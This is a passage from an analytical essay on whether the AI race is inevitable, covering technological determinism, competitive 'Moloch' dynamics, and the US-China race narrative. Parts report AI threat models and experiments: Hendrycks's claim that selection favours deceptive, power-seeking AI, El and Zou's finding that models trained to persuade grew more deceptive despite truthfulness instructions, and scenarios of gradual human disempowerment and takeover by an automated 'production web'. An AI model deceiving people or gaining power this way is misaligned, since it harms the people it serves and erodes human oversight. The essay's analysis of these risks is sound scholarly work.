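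Independent discovery is almost certainly common, but the 1922 list is weaker evidence than people often suppose because the discoveries on it, though independent, were not always simultaneous. One entry lists both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some 1,800 years apart, for the principle of hydrostatics. Another lists claims to the pendulum clock from 1575, 1582 and 1656. Ogburn and Thomas took their cases from histories of science and acknowledged that it was sometimes hard to decide whether two people had made the same contribution. Since they looked only for duplicates, their list can't show what share of all inventions had more than one inventor.

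The psychologist Dean Simonton combined this list with others to get 1,546 cases. Kelly reports that Simonton found the numbers of cases with two, three, four or more discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent chance events produce. Kelly takes this to mean that inventors are nearly interchangeable. But a Poisson distribution also allows for discoveries that nobody makes, and how many there are depends on the average number of discoverers per discovery. The table shows the calculation for two hypothetical averages.

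| Number of people who make a given discovery | If the average is 1 | If the average is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 1% |
| One | 37% | 3% |
| Two | 18% | 8% |
| Three | 6% | 14% |
| Four or more | 2% | 73% |

With an average of 5, almost every possible discovery gets made, but groups of three should be more common than pairs. Most entries on Ogburn and Thomas's list name just two people, which looks more like an average of 1. At that average, more than a third of the discoveries within reach in a given period would have gone unmade, though someone might have made them later. But as Merton pointed out, publication stops other researchers from finishing, which keeps the recorded numbers low. The data therefore fit either possibility, that nearly every discovery was bound to happen or that many were missed.

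### What simultaneous invention leaves open

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, but they belonged to the same scientific culture and had both read the same book by Thomas Malthus. Cases like theirs show that stopping one person would not have stopped the idea, because others were able to reach it too. Such cases are much weaker evidence of what would have happened if a law, a war or a loss of funding had affected all of those people at once.

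They do not fix the timing either. Kelly quotes the biographer Walter Isaacson's view that someone else would have come up with relativity without Einstein, "but not for at least ten years or more". Kelly presents this as a small lead, though a delay of that length could be enough for safety work. An invention can take even longer to become useful. Asterisk notes that gunsmiths were making revolvers in the 1500s, although revolvers became common only in the 1800s.

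The two-year gap before GPT-4 is also weaker evidence for determinism than it may seem. It shows how quickly one company used the necessary computing power once it existed, but that power existed only because people had paid for the chips. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025), a reply on the Cosmos Institute's blog, points to other decisions behind the AI boom. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit, without expecting a return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, though most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that estimate, and a determinist would say that another company would soon have made similar choices, but the determinist would have to show that this would have happened soon.

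Physical laws sometimes leave a designer with very little choice. The lecture notes describe an example from the engineer Walter Vincenti, who studied Thomas Edison's electric lighting. Edison wanted people to be able to turn each lamp on and off separately, as they could with gas lighting. That required parallel circuits, in which every lamp receives the same voltage and the supply line carries the sum of the lamps' currents.

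Suppose each lamp needs 100 watts. Power is voltage times current, so a lamp draws 10 amps at 10 volts but only 1 amp at 100 volts. The power wasted in a wire rises with the square of the current, so supplying the same lamps through the same wire would waste 100 times as much power at 10 volts as at 100. Thicker copper would reduce the waste, but it cost too much. Edison therefore needed a high voltage and a small current, which meant a lamp with a resistance of about 100 ohms instead of 1.

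Vincenti concluded that once Edison had decided to compete with gas lighting, he had little choice about how to design his system. But Edison made that decision himself, and Vincenti said he did not see "any simple, literal technological determinism" here. If Edison had wanted to light streets, where the lamps can all go on and off together, low-resistance arc lamps in a series circuit would have worked.

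The same notes include a case in which people had more freedom. In the 1870s and 1880s, cyclists disagreed about what a bicycle was for. Young men with money and nerve liked the high-wheeled penny-farthing, which was fast and dangerous, while women were not supposed to ride it. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that the modern "safety" bicycle won because of which groups took it up, and that nothing in the technology made it the only possible result. A determinist can reply that most of the world now rides safety bicycles anyway. That is a fair point about bicycles, but the eventual arrival of a safer design is less reassuring when a technology's early, dangerous version could kill everyone first.

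### Societies that developed apart

Isolated societies provide a better test, because their inventors could not have read the same books. Kelly describes hunters in both the Amazon and Borneo who used blowguns with poisoned darts, carried the darts in a quill, and held the long tube with both hands near the mouth. With a statistician's help, he also compared the order in which 53 prehistoric innovations appeared in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia with Australia, using a list of innovations that the archaeologist John Troeng had found in each of these three regions. The correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order.

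This correlation is impressive, but some of the order was bound to match, since textiles need thread and an axe needs a blade. More importantly, the list includes only innovations that appeared in all three regions. The correlation therefore shows that societies which developed the same things tended to do so in the same order, but not how often they developed different things. Only 22 of the 53 innovations also arose independently in the Americas. With the Americas included, the correlation across all four regions was 0.85. Some of the other 31 may have come to the Americas with the first settlers or left no trace there.

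Drago collects cases in which societies differed in the technologies they used. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. A common explanation is that they had no animals suitable for pulling carts, but Drago points out that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas and loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete was extremely durable, but people lost the knowledge of how to make it for almost two thousand years.

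Barnett and colleagues could answer that wheels are common in Mexico now, and that people eventually recovered the lost techniques. Drago replies that no evidence could refute a theory with no deadline, and that the spread of a technology is different from its invention. The Spanish brought the wheeled cart to Mexico, which had not developed it independently.

A determinist might instead dismiss such cases as too old to matter. Maas's essay *No True Scotland* examines several ways of deciding which societies count as properly technological, and finds problems with all of them. If a civilization must have writing, bureaucracy and stone monuments to count, then it is circular to say that all civilizations converged on them. Cahokia, a large hierarchical society in North America, had no writing, and the cities of the Indus Valley seem to have been much more equal than other early states. The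 surviving record is also biased toward stone, because wood burns. In the second century AD, for example, the Kushans built wooden towers over 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, and lightning eventually burned them down.

Heilbroner later offered the best reason for giving modern cases more weight. In a passage Maas quotes, he argued that capitalism creates an "economic force field" that guides how people use new technology, so technology followed a much more regular path in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. The historian Peter Perdue replied that farming societies before industrialization were hardly static, and that the industrial take-off was less abrupt than people once thought. Maas adds that slower change can make one technology's effects easier to isolate, because the next one doesn't arrive and obscure them.

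Both can be right, because the ancient cases refute the claim that all societies must develop the same technologies but offer little evidence about how much freedom a company has when it must sell to investors and keep up with rivals. Heilbroner's answer is still a concession, since if the regularity comes from capitalism, it isn't a property of the tech tree.

### Whether people can steer

Barnett and colleagues begin their essay by claiming that roughly the same technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever people decide, but they later defend this only for technologies that give quick, overwhelming advantages. Drago objects that this narrower claim can become circular too. A determinist can say that a technology's advantages were decisive if people failed to hold it back, and not decisive if they succeeded. The claim would be testable if its defenders said in advance which technologies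 qualify. Barnett and colleagues name full automation, but they set no date by which it must arrive.

Drago's most useful example is renewable energy. Barnett and colleagues say that people can restrain a technology when it has a good substitute, and fossil fuels long lacked one. Governments and investors funded solar and wind power before either could compete on price, and both became cheap enough to do so. If people can create substitutes, whether a technology is replaceable depends partly on what they decided to fund years earlier. Drago hopes for something similar with AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. He admits this would be difficult. The comparison is also imperfect, because a solar panel supplies the same electricity as a coal plant, whereas an AI tool that still needs a worker may never be as cheap as one that doesn't.

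Like Bostrom, Drago thinks people can sometimes get protective technologies before dangerous ones. As he puts it, nobody needs bigger arrows before building bigger shields. A determinist can partly answer this, because a defence sometimes depends on studying the attack. That is a reason to examine each pair of technologies separately, but it doesn't show that the order is always fixed.

Drago also accuses Mechanize of not acting as if it believes its own theory, since people who think something is inevitable shouldn't need to recruit anyone to bring it about. He compares its founders to Marx, who called revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet urging it on. This is his weakest argument. As Cohen said of Marx's theory, an outcome can be inevitable because of what people will do. Barnett and colleagues can consistently say that others would eventually automate the economy without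 them and still want it done sooner.

Other critics of the essay argue that a few people at a few moments influence history far more than everyone else. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. His superiors might also have doubted the warning, so a different officer would not necessarily have started a nuclear war. But if such moments can decide what happens, small differences between people could lead to very different histories.

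Determinists answer that Petrov had no effect on whether nuclear missiles existed, since they had arrived decades earlier and remained afterwards. This is true, so his decision is not a counterexample to the claim that technologies arrive whatever anyone decides. But the claim is of limited use for judging the risk of catastrophe, because Petrov's decision concerned whether missiles that already existed would kill hundreds of millions of people. Barnett and colleagues could be right that AI will arrive that replaces every worker, without that settling whether it is safe.

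Their strongest remaining premise is that any country that refuses AI will quickly fall behind its rivals. Rivalry would explain why differences between isolated societies could last for thousands of years and then disappear after contact, as they did in Mexico. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed military and economic competition as the mechanism behind such patterns. Competition does not always favour the more advanced technology, and Maas notes that established states sometimes fell to enemies who lacked their tools. But where competition does favour it, a country may adopt a technology its people would rather not have, for fear of what other countries will do with it.

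## The view that competition produces what nobody wants

The same fear can make rivals give up things they value. *Notes From Moloch*, a blog post about competition, gives a small example. A public school system moved the start of its year from late August to early August to give pupils more time to prepare for end-of-year tests. The blogger expects other schools to do the same to keep up. Once they all have, no school will have an advantage, and families will have lost their August holidays.

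### How the process works

This is a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower a standard step by step because each fears losing to the others. Suppose several companies each test a new AI system for six months before releasing it. The least cautious company releases its system after four months and takes customers from the others. Some of them cut their own testing to four months, and any that refuse lose business and may eventually close. Once all the remaining companies test for four months, one can get ahead again by cutting to three. The industry becomes less careful even though no company wanted that.

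The process depends on three conditions. Cutting corners has to be profitable, and it won't be if the faults that testing would have found cost more to fix after release. Rivals also have to be able to exploit a company's restraint. If long contracts tie customers to a careful company, it can take its time without losing them. Finally, the standard has to go unenforced, since a regulator that made every company test for six months would remove the advantage of releasing early. Unlike technological determinism, this view implies that people can stop the process by changing these conditions.

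### Competition between states over centuries

In 2015, Allan Dafoe proposed a theory, military–economic adaptationism, to explain why technological determinism sometimes looks true. He argued that economic and military competition confines the development of sociotechnical systems to deterministic paths. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organizations and rules that make it work, such as a railway with its timetables and signalmen. A state with a weaker army or a poorer economy may lose its territory to a rival, or copy the rival to avoid losing it. Either way, the remaining systems come to resemble each other, whether or not anyone likes them.

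Dafoe thought that determinists and their critics could both be right because they often study different scales. Choice matters most in small groups and over short periods, while determinism holds better for whole societies over long periods. For example, a general's preference might have decided which musket an army bought in a particular year, but no great power could have kept fighting with pikes and bows until 1900.

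He treated his theory as a special case of sociotechnical selectionism, a more general theory in which other pressures also help determine which systems spread. Riders who preferred the safety bicycle to the penny-farthing exerted one such pressure. How closely a technology follows a fixed path should therefore depend on how strong military and economic competition is compared with the other pressures.

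Dafoe's theory gives Barnett and colleagues the mechanism they need, but it also limits what they can conclude. Dafoe expected choice to matter among small groups and over short periods, and the AI race has so far involved a small number of companies over a few years. His theory is a much better guide to whether societies will eventually use AI than to how carefully a company will test its next model. Yet if that model caused a catastrophe, the company's decision about testing would matter more than the long-term trend.

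### Moloch and the fish farms

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote the best-known popular version of the view, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom worshippers sacrificed children. The poet Allen Ginsberg used the name for whatever makes civilization cruel, and Alexander uses it for systems that everyone hates and nobody can change alone. He personifies these systems to emphasize that they are not agents.

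One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each owned by a different company. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month. If all thousand pollute, no farm earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700.

Then an owner called Steve disconnects his filter. He saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own pollution, so he earns $999 while the others each earn $699. They notice and start to copy him.

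| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

Once 400 owners have disconnected, Steve earns less than he did when everyone used a filter. He proposes a pact, and everyone signs it except Mike, who now earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others begin to disconnect again.

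An owner gains $299 a month by disconnecting their filter, no matter how many others are running, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everybody to pollute and earn nothing. A fine of more than $299 a month would make every owner want a filter, but somebody would have to be able to collect it. The standard can collapse without any farm going bankrupt, because the owners only have to copy a neighbour who is making more money.

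Alexander also asks why such processes haven't already reduced everyone to bare subsistence. As *Notes From Moloch* quotes him, he can think of "three bad reasons" and one good one. The bad reasons are:

- Excess resources. When there is plenty for everyone, people can survive without sacrificing everything else they value.
- Physical limitations. Some cruelty doesn't pay, since a slaveholder who starves his slaves gets less work out of them.
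- Utility maximization. Companies and politicians have to please customers and voters to succeed.

Coordination, which includes governments and social customs, is the good restraint on competition. People can strengthen it on purpose, whereas new technology may remove the other restraints. A slaveholder who could use machines that need no food, for example, would no longer have a practical reason to feed anyone.

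Pleasing customers is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Alexander imagines a coffee grower who finds a pesticide that raises the harvest but poisons the drinkers, who don't know about it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that poisons don't keep getting into the coffee. In *Perfect Competition*, he argues that perfect competition would destroy everything of value, and that since much of value remains, competition must be imperfect. This is a good answer to the claim that competition always wins, but it's less reassuring about AI, which could bring competition closer to perfect by replacing workers who get tired, have scruples or resign.

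Another reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and suggests that making them 95 percent selfish would change the outcome. In the lake example, suppose each owner values a dollar of a neighbour's profit at 5 cents. A filter earns the 999 neighbours $999, which its owner values at about $50, and earns the owner $1. The total of $51 is far less than the filter's $300 cost. To make the filter worth buying, the owner would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents, though 5 cents would be enough if filters cost $40.

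A little goodwill can therefore solve the problem when the shared harm is much larger than the sacrifice needed to prevent it. An AI catastrophe would be an extreme case. But a company that slows down may not reduce the danger at all if its rivals carry on, whereas a filter always removes some waste.

### A test for tragedies

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, uses cases like the lake to define a structural tragedy as any situation that meets five conditions. There must be several independent actors, and each must choose between two options, one of which harms the other actors. The harmful option must benefit each actor more, whatever the others do. Everyone must be worse off when all choose it than when all refrain. Finally, an agreement must be hard to enforce.

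Dasdan first applies this view to working hours. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week, or 780 hours a year. Output per hour has since risen about eightfold, yet people typically work 1,350 to 2,200 hours a year, or more. Dasdan's explanation is that a company that uses higher productivity to shorten the working day loses to one that uses it to produce more.

But some of the research Dasdan reviews suggests that competition is only part of the explanation. Annual hours in industrialized countries fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, although the decline had largely stopped by the 1970s. Another study he cites attributes most of the difference in hours between the United States and Europe to European labour regulations, which unions had promoted. Dasdan replies that such gains are partial and costly, and that they erode. Even so, hours in 2000 were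 far shorter than in 1870, though companies were still competing.

He also argues that AI development meets all five conditions, and that governing transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than controlling nuclear weapons or preventing bank runs. But his test may be too easy to pass. He counts bank runs as structural tragedies, even though the third condition fails in Diamond's bank, where depositors do better by waiting if the others wait. The third condition also fails for AI if the race is a stag hunt.

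As real-world evidence, he cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This shows how quickly enemies at war will adopt a useful weapon. It is weak evidence about rivals who believe a technology could destroy them both, because neither army had to fear that its own drones would destroy both sides.

### The production web

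*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), describes how competition between many companies could end in human extinction. In his story, companies adopt software that first advises managers and then replaces them. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so the others have to automate too. Automated companies in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until they can operate without any other businesses. Critch calls this network the production web.

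The web sells people goods at very low prices, so it is hard to prove in court that it harms them. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the web and cannot shut it down. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

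Critch then changes the details of the story, but the ending stays the same. In some versions, software replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business and the strict ones give in. He calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the group keeps going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to stay away.

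He infers that fixing or closing one company would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure on all the companies. He doesn't think this contradicts the statement that the companies destroyed humanity, though the two descriptions suggest different remedies.

Other researchers objected that the companies in the story seem to have the wrong goals from the start. If each automated company did what its shareholders wanted, it would surely keep them supplied with air and food. Critch answered that competition would gradually weaken the shareholders' control. At first an automated chief executive would consult the board regularly. These meetings would slow the company down, so the board would ask for fewer of them, while wishing that every other board would stop cutting back on meetings.

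The disagreement is about how much of a handicap it is to look after people. Critch accepts that the handicap would be tiny in the long run, but he thinks companies that ignored human values could win before then. Whether they could depends on how close the race is and how much time the meetings take, which we can't learn from the story.

In another of his stories, two countries have systems for detecting attacks, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. This happens whether retaliation is automatic or carried out by human officers under orders. But Petrov was in a similar position in 1983 and judged the warning to be false. A process is agent-agnostic only if different people would act the same way in it, and sometimes they act differently.

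### Natural selection among AI systems

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to AI systems themselves. He argued that they meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and the most useful ones spread most widely. He expected competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that replace people, deceive them and gain power. He called such systems selfish in the biological sense, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

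He also doubted that the usual reasons for cooperation would protect people. Animals and humans often help those who can return the favour, but humans may have little to offer AI systems much more capable than themselves.

The way developers select AI systems may be more like breeding than natural selection. Farmers have bred cattle to be docile, and developers could likewise keep only the systems that behave well. But developers can select only for what they can observe. If a system that only appears honest does as well in their tests as an honest one, they have no reason to prefer the honest one.

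Batu El and James Zou found some support for this worry in an October 2025 experiment, *Moloch's Bargain*. The title alludes to Alexander's essay, as Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* explains. El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. Both kinds of deception increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

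The experiment selected for success, and lying increased along with it, although nobody had selected for lying. The audiences were simulated, however. El and Zou could also measure the deception, so a company that looked for it could have penalized it, but a company that expected to lose sales by penalizing it would have a reason not to look.

### Losing control a little at a time

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower version of the danger, which they called gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that needs its citizens' taxes and its soldiers' obedience cannot ignore them entirely. If AI systems did most of the work and the fighting, governments would have less need to consider what people wanted. Each replacement might look sensible, and any company or country that refused would fall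 behind. People could lose their influence without a war, a coup or an AI system that set out to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues also expected losses in one area to worsen losses in others. For example, people with less economic power would find it harder to influence laws, and those laws could then weaken their economic position further. In this scenario, unlike the production web, humanity could permanently lose control while remaining alive and even prosperous.

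*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the loss of human control into stages. People transfer important decisions to AI, then lose real influence over events, and then lose any realistic way of getting it back. Each stage needs its own evidence, because someone who delegates a decision may still be able to reverse it, replace the system or change the rules.

Competition explains the first stage well, since delegation saves time and money. The last stage is harder to explain, because owners and governments have good reason to keep the power to change their minds. Competition would erode that power only if keeping it were expensive, which it might be if a company had to keep paying people who could do the work without AI.

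### Short-sighted competition

Rivals may race even when all of them would eventually lose by it. This can happen when competition is myopic, meaning that the parties give a lot of weight to near-term gains and little to later losses they would share. For example, the managers of a listed company report its profits every quarter. Spending on safety lowers those profits now, while the accident it prevents might have happened years later, under different managers.

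Elections can have the same effect. *Notes From Moloch* quotes Alexander's argument that shorter prison sentences would be good policy, but that politicians avoid them because a released prisoner might commit a murder. Opponents would use the murder at the next election, while the policy's benefits would be spread thinly over many people and years.

Whether a company guards against a future loss can depend on how heavily it discounts the future and how much of the loss would fall on others. Suppose that skipping a test saves a company $100 million today but creates a 1 percent chance of a $20 billion loss in ten years. The expected loss is $200 million. A company that discounts the future at 3 percent a year values that loss at about $149 million today, so it runs the test. At 15 percent, it values the loss at only about $49 million and skips the test. But if other people would bear nine-tenths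 of the loss, even a company discounting at 3 percent would count only about $15 million and skip the test.

However, patience can help rivals cooperate if they meet repeatedly. In the game between Susan and Roberto, suppose each works hard until the other slacks, and then slacks forever. If Susan slacks first, she gets 8 points instead of 7 in that round, but 6 instead of 7 in every later round. If she values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, her later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds her one-point gain when *d* is above one-half. She therefore keeps working if *d* is 0.9, because she would lose 9 points to gain 1, but slacks if *d* is 0.3, because she would lose only 0.43.

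Dasdan points out that such cooperation also requires players to see what the others do and to have no known last round. He argues that AI development does not meet these requirements. It would certainly not meet the second if one company could win a permanent lead, because its rivals would have no later round in which to punish it.

Competition can make people short-sighted. Even a patient company has little reason to plan ten years ahead if it expects that slowing down would bankrupt it within two. More far-sighted managers would not help much unless its rivals also slowed down.

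### Markets that reward safety

Critch acknowledges that some industries compete to be safer, citing 2020 research by Will Hunt on the aviation industry. Competition can raise standards or keep them at a middling level, and its effect may vary by industry. An airline with a reputation for crashing would lose passengers, so neglecting safety would be unprofitable.

AI companies have a similar incentive to prevent faults that their customers notice. A business won't keep paying for a system that deletes its files. The incentive is much weaker for harms that fall on other people or show up only years later. It also depends on customers being able to switch to another company after an accident, which they couldn't do if a catastrophe killed them. So a company can compete hard on reliability while neglecting the largest risks.

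### Can a race between three or four companies work this way?

Selection needs variation and time, and a race between three or four companies may offer little of either. In biology, chance has a larger effect in small populations, so which AI company survives could depend more on a lawsuit or a lucky hire than on how much it spends on safety. A few companies could also reach an agreement more easily than a thousand fish farmers could.

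Having fewer owners can even remove the problem. Suppose three companies owned the farms on Alexander's lake, with about 333 each. Disconnecting one filter would still save its owner $300, but it would now cost that owner $1 at each of its 333 farms, so every owner would keep its filters running without a pact or a fine. With four owners of 250 farms each, disconnecting would be profitable again. Most of the people at risk from AI do not own any of the AI companies, so reducing the number of companies would do much less to make those companies take the harm into account.

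Defenders of the competitive view can also answer that there is variation within companies as well as between them. Each company trains many versions of its models and chooses among them, and its teams compete for money and computing power. Hendrycks's argument applies to this selection even if no company ever closes.

Their better answer is that companies don't have to wait for selection. Executives can foresee what would happen to a company that fell behind, and cut testing before it happens to theirs. This explains how a race could begin quickly among very few companies, but it also makes the race depend on what executives believe about each other, as in the stag hunt.

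## The view that the race is a choice and that calling it inevitable helps to cause it

Those who hold the third position argue that rivals race only as long as each expects the other to race. They think this expectation rests on doubtful claims about the prize and the rival, and that repeating the claims helps to make them true. If they are right, people might slow a race by correcting rivals' false beliefs about each other, or start one by spreading such beliefs.

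People who hold this view don't deny that developers are hurrying. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, the AI researcher Grace (2026) compares developers to cities that drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but it doesn't follow that racing is good for them.

### How beliefs can start a race

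Whether a belief can cause a race depends on what each side stands to gain or lose. Grace (2022) compared three simple games in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. In an ordinary arms race, a side uses 1 unit to build weapons and takes 10 from the other if it builds alone, for a net gain of 9. If both build, each loses 1. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, whether or not the other does.

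In what Grace calls a suicide race, both sides lose 10 units if either builds, and a side that builds loses 1 more. Neither side has any reason to build, even if the other is about to.

In Grace's remaining game, if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that everything is destroyed and a 50 percent chance that the ordinary arms race follows. The table gives the average payoffs, with side A's first.

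| | B builds | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| A refrains | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt, since each side does best to copy the other. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B will build. A then expects to lose 1 unit by refraining and 1.5 by building, so it refrains. Building becomes the better choice once A's estimate passes 20 percent. If a speech or a newspaper advertisement raises the estimate to 30 percent, A expects to lose 3 units by refraining and 2.5 by building, so it builds. B now has a good reason to build too, even if it had never intended to.

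Talk can't have this effect in every game. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, both sides would build if they put the chance of destruction below 45 percent, and neither would if they put it above 90 percent. Beliefs about the rival matter only between those thresholds. Grace made up the payoffs to illustrate the point, and extinction would surely be worse than ten times the cost of building. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall to about 8 percent. The upper one would stay at 90 percent, because a side that refrains while its rival builds faces the same chance of destruction. A worse disaster therefore makes it easier for rivals who trust each other to refrain together, but it gives neither a reason to refrain alone.

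Grace also built a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and some of its safety work helps the other. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival spends nothing on safety. Switching entirely from speed to safety cuts a side's chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero. Its best choice is still to put everything into safety, because half of the benefit reaches the rival, which will now win. That result depends on the rival using the safety research, and Grace says the model is probably not very good. It does show that even a rival that puts everything into speed isn't always a reason to race.

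The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe how talk of an AI race between countries could become self-fulfilling. Each country sees the other's spending as a threat and spends more in response, and each round of spending seems to confirm the threat. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

Race talk can also weaken people in the rival country who want to be careful. In 2025, the American government published an AI plan whose first line declared a race for global dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai soon afterwards said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

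Actions as well as words can feed the race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American limits on technology exports push China to seek ways to pressure the United States. Such limits would worry the Chinese government even if no American official called AI a race.

### The missile gap

The United States has raced against an imaginary lead before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many Americans came to believe their country was falling dangerously behind, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The table compares American intelligence estimates with the actual number of Soviet missiles.

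| Date of estimate | Period it covered | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Actual number | 1961 | About 4 |

The United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union, and early spy satellites helped analysts correct the mistaken belief that it was behind. The American build-up continued anyway, and by 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. That year the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He said planners had prepared for what the Soviets might be able to build. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union expanded its own force, and by the early 1970s it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

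This fits the self-fulfilling account well, because a false belief encouraged one side to build, which gave the other a real reason to build. But the belief was not the only cause. Kennedy's government kept adding missiles after it knew the gap didn't exist, partly because the Air Force and its supporters in Congress wanted even more. The Soviets had other reasons to build, including their retreat in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Khrushchev's boasting had also encouraged Americans to believe in the gap. Without this belief, the two countries would probably still have competed, but with fewer missiles.

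### Are the United States and China racing to the same goal?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the risks of talking about an AI race as well as the risks of running one. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation instead. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected some real changes. Companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers, and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI.

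Ó hÉigeartaigh took the argument further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which questions whether China is in the race that Americans describe. He concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

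Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim concerns the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. His newspaper article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with China's focus on long-term development. Two countries can compete hard in AI without both trying to reach AGI first.

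Evidence from 2026 mostly supports him. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on getting industries to use AI. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI. The government also had not made a concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but they have had less money for it. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

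Transformer's article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it doesn't independently confirm his view. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues reached the similar but more cautious conclusion that China did not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence, at least in public. They added that the United States had not consistently behaved like a country in a race either, since it had repeatedly loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China.

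Earlier Chinese targets also look fairly ordinary. The journalist Lovely points out in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that China's 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth about $190 billion in today's money by 2030. A market forecast that did not assume AGI gave $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States.

This evidence has two limits. A government would not announce a secret project in a published plan, and the Manhattan Project was secret. A country could also build dangerous AI without aiming at AGI, by improving the systems its factories and armies use.

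If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, though, it matters a lot who the racers are. American law could slow every American company at once, so none would have to fear losing to another that obeyed it. The main objection to such a law is that China would win. Much of the case against regulating the companies therefore depends on there being a race between countries, even if the fastest race is between the companies.

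### Would a lead last?

The belief in a race also depends on there being something to win. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line comparable to the first Moon landing. A temporary lead would become a permanent victory only if the leader used it to conquer or disable its rival, and few politicians who talk of winning admit to wanting that.

They also think that when a leader in AI goes faster, it may help its rivals go faster too, because it gives away much of what it learns. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind.

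Some leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest circuits on computer chips. Both depend on huge factories and on skills that engineers can't easily write down, whereas researchers can copy many advances in AI from papers and products. But AI also needs enormous quantities of chips and electricity, so it may be more like chip-making machines than Arbel and Tokson suggest.

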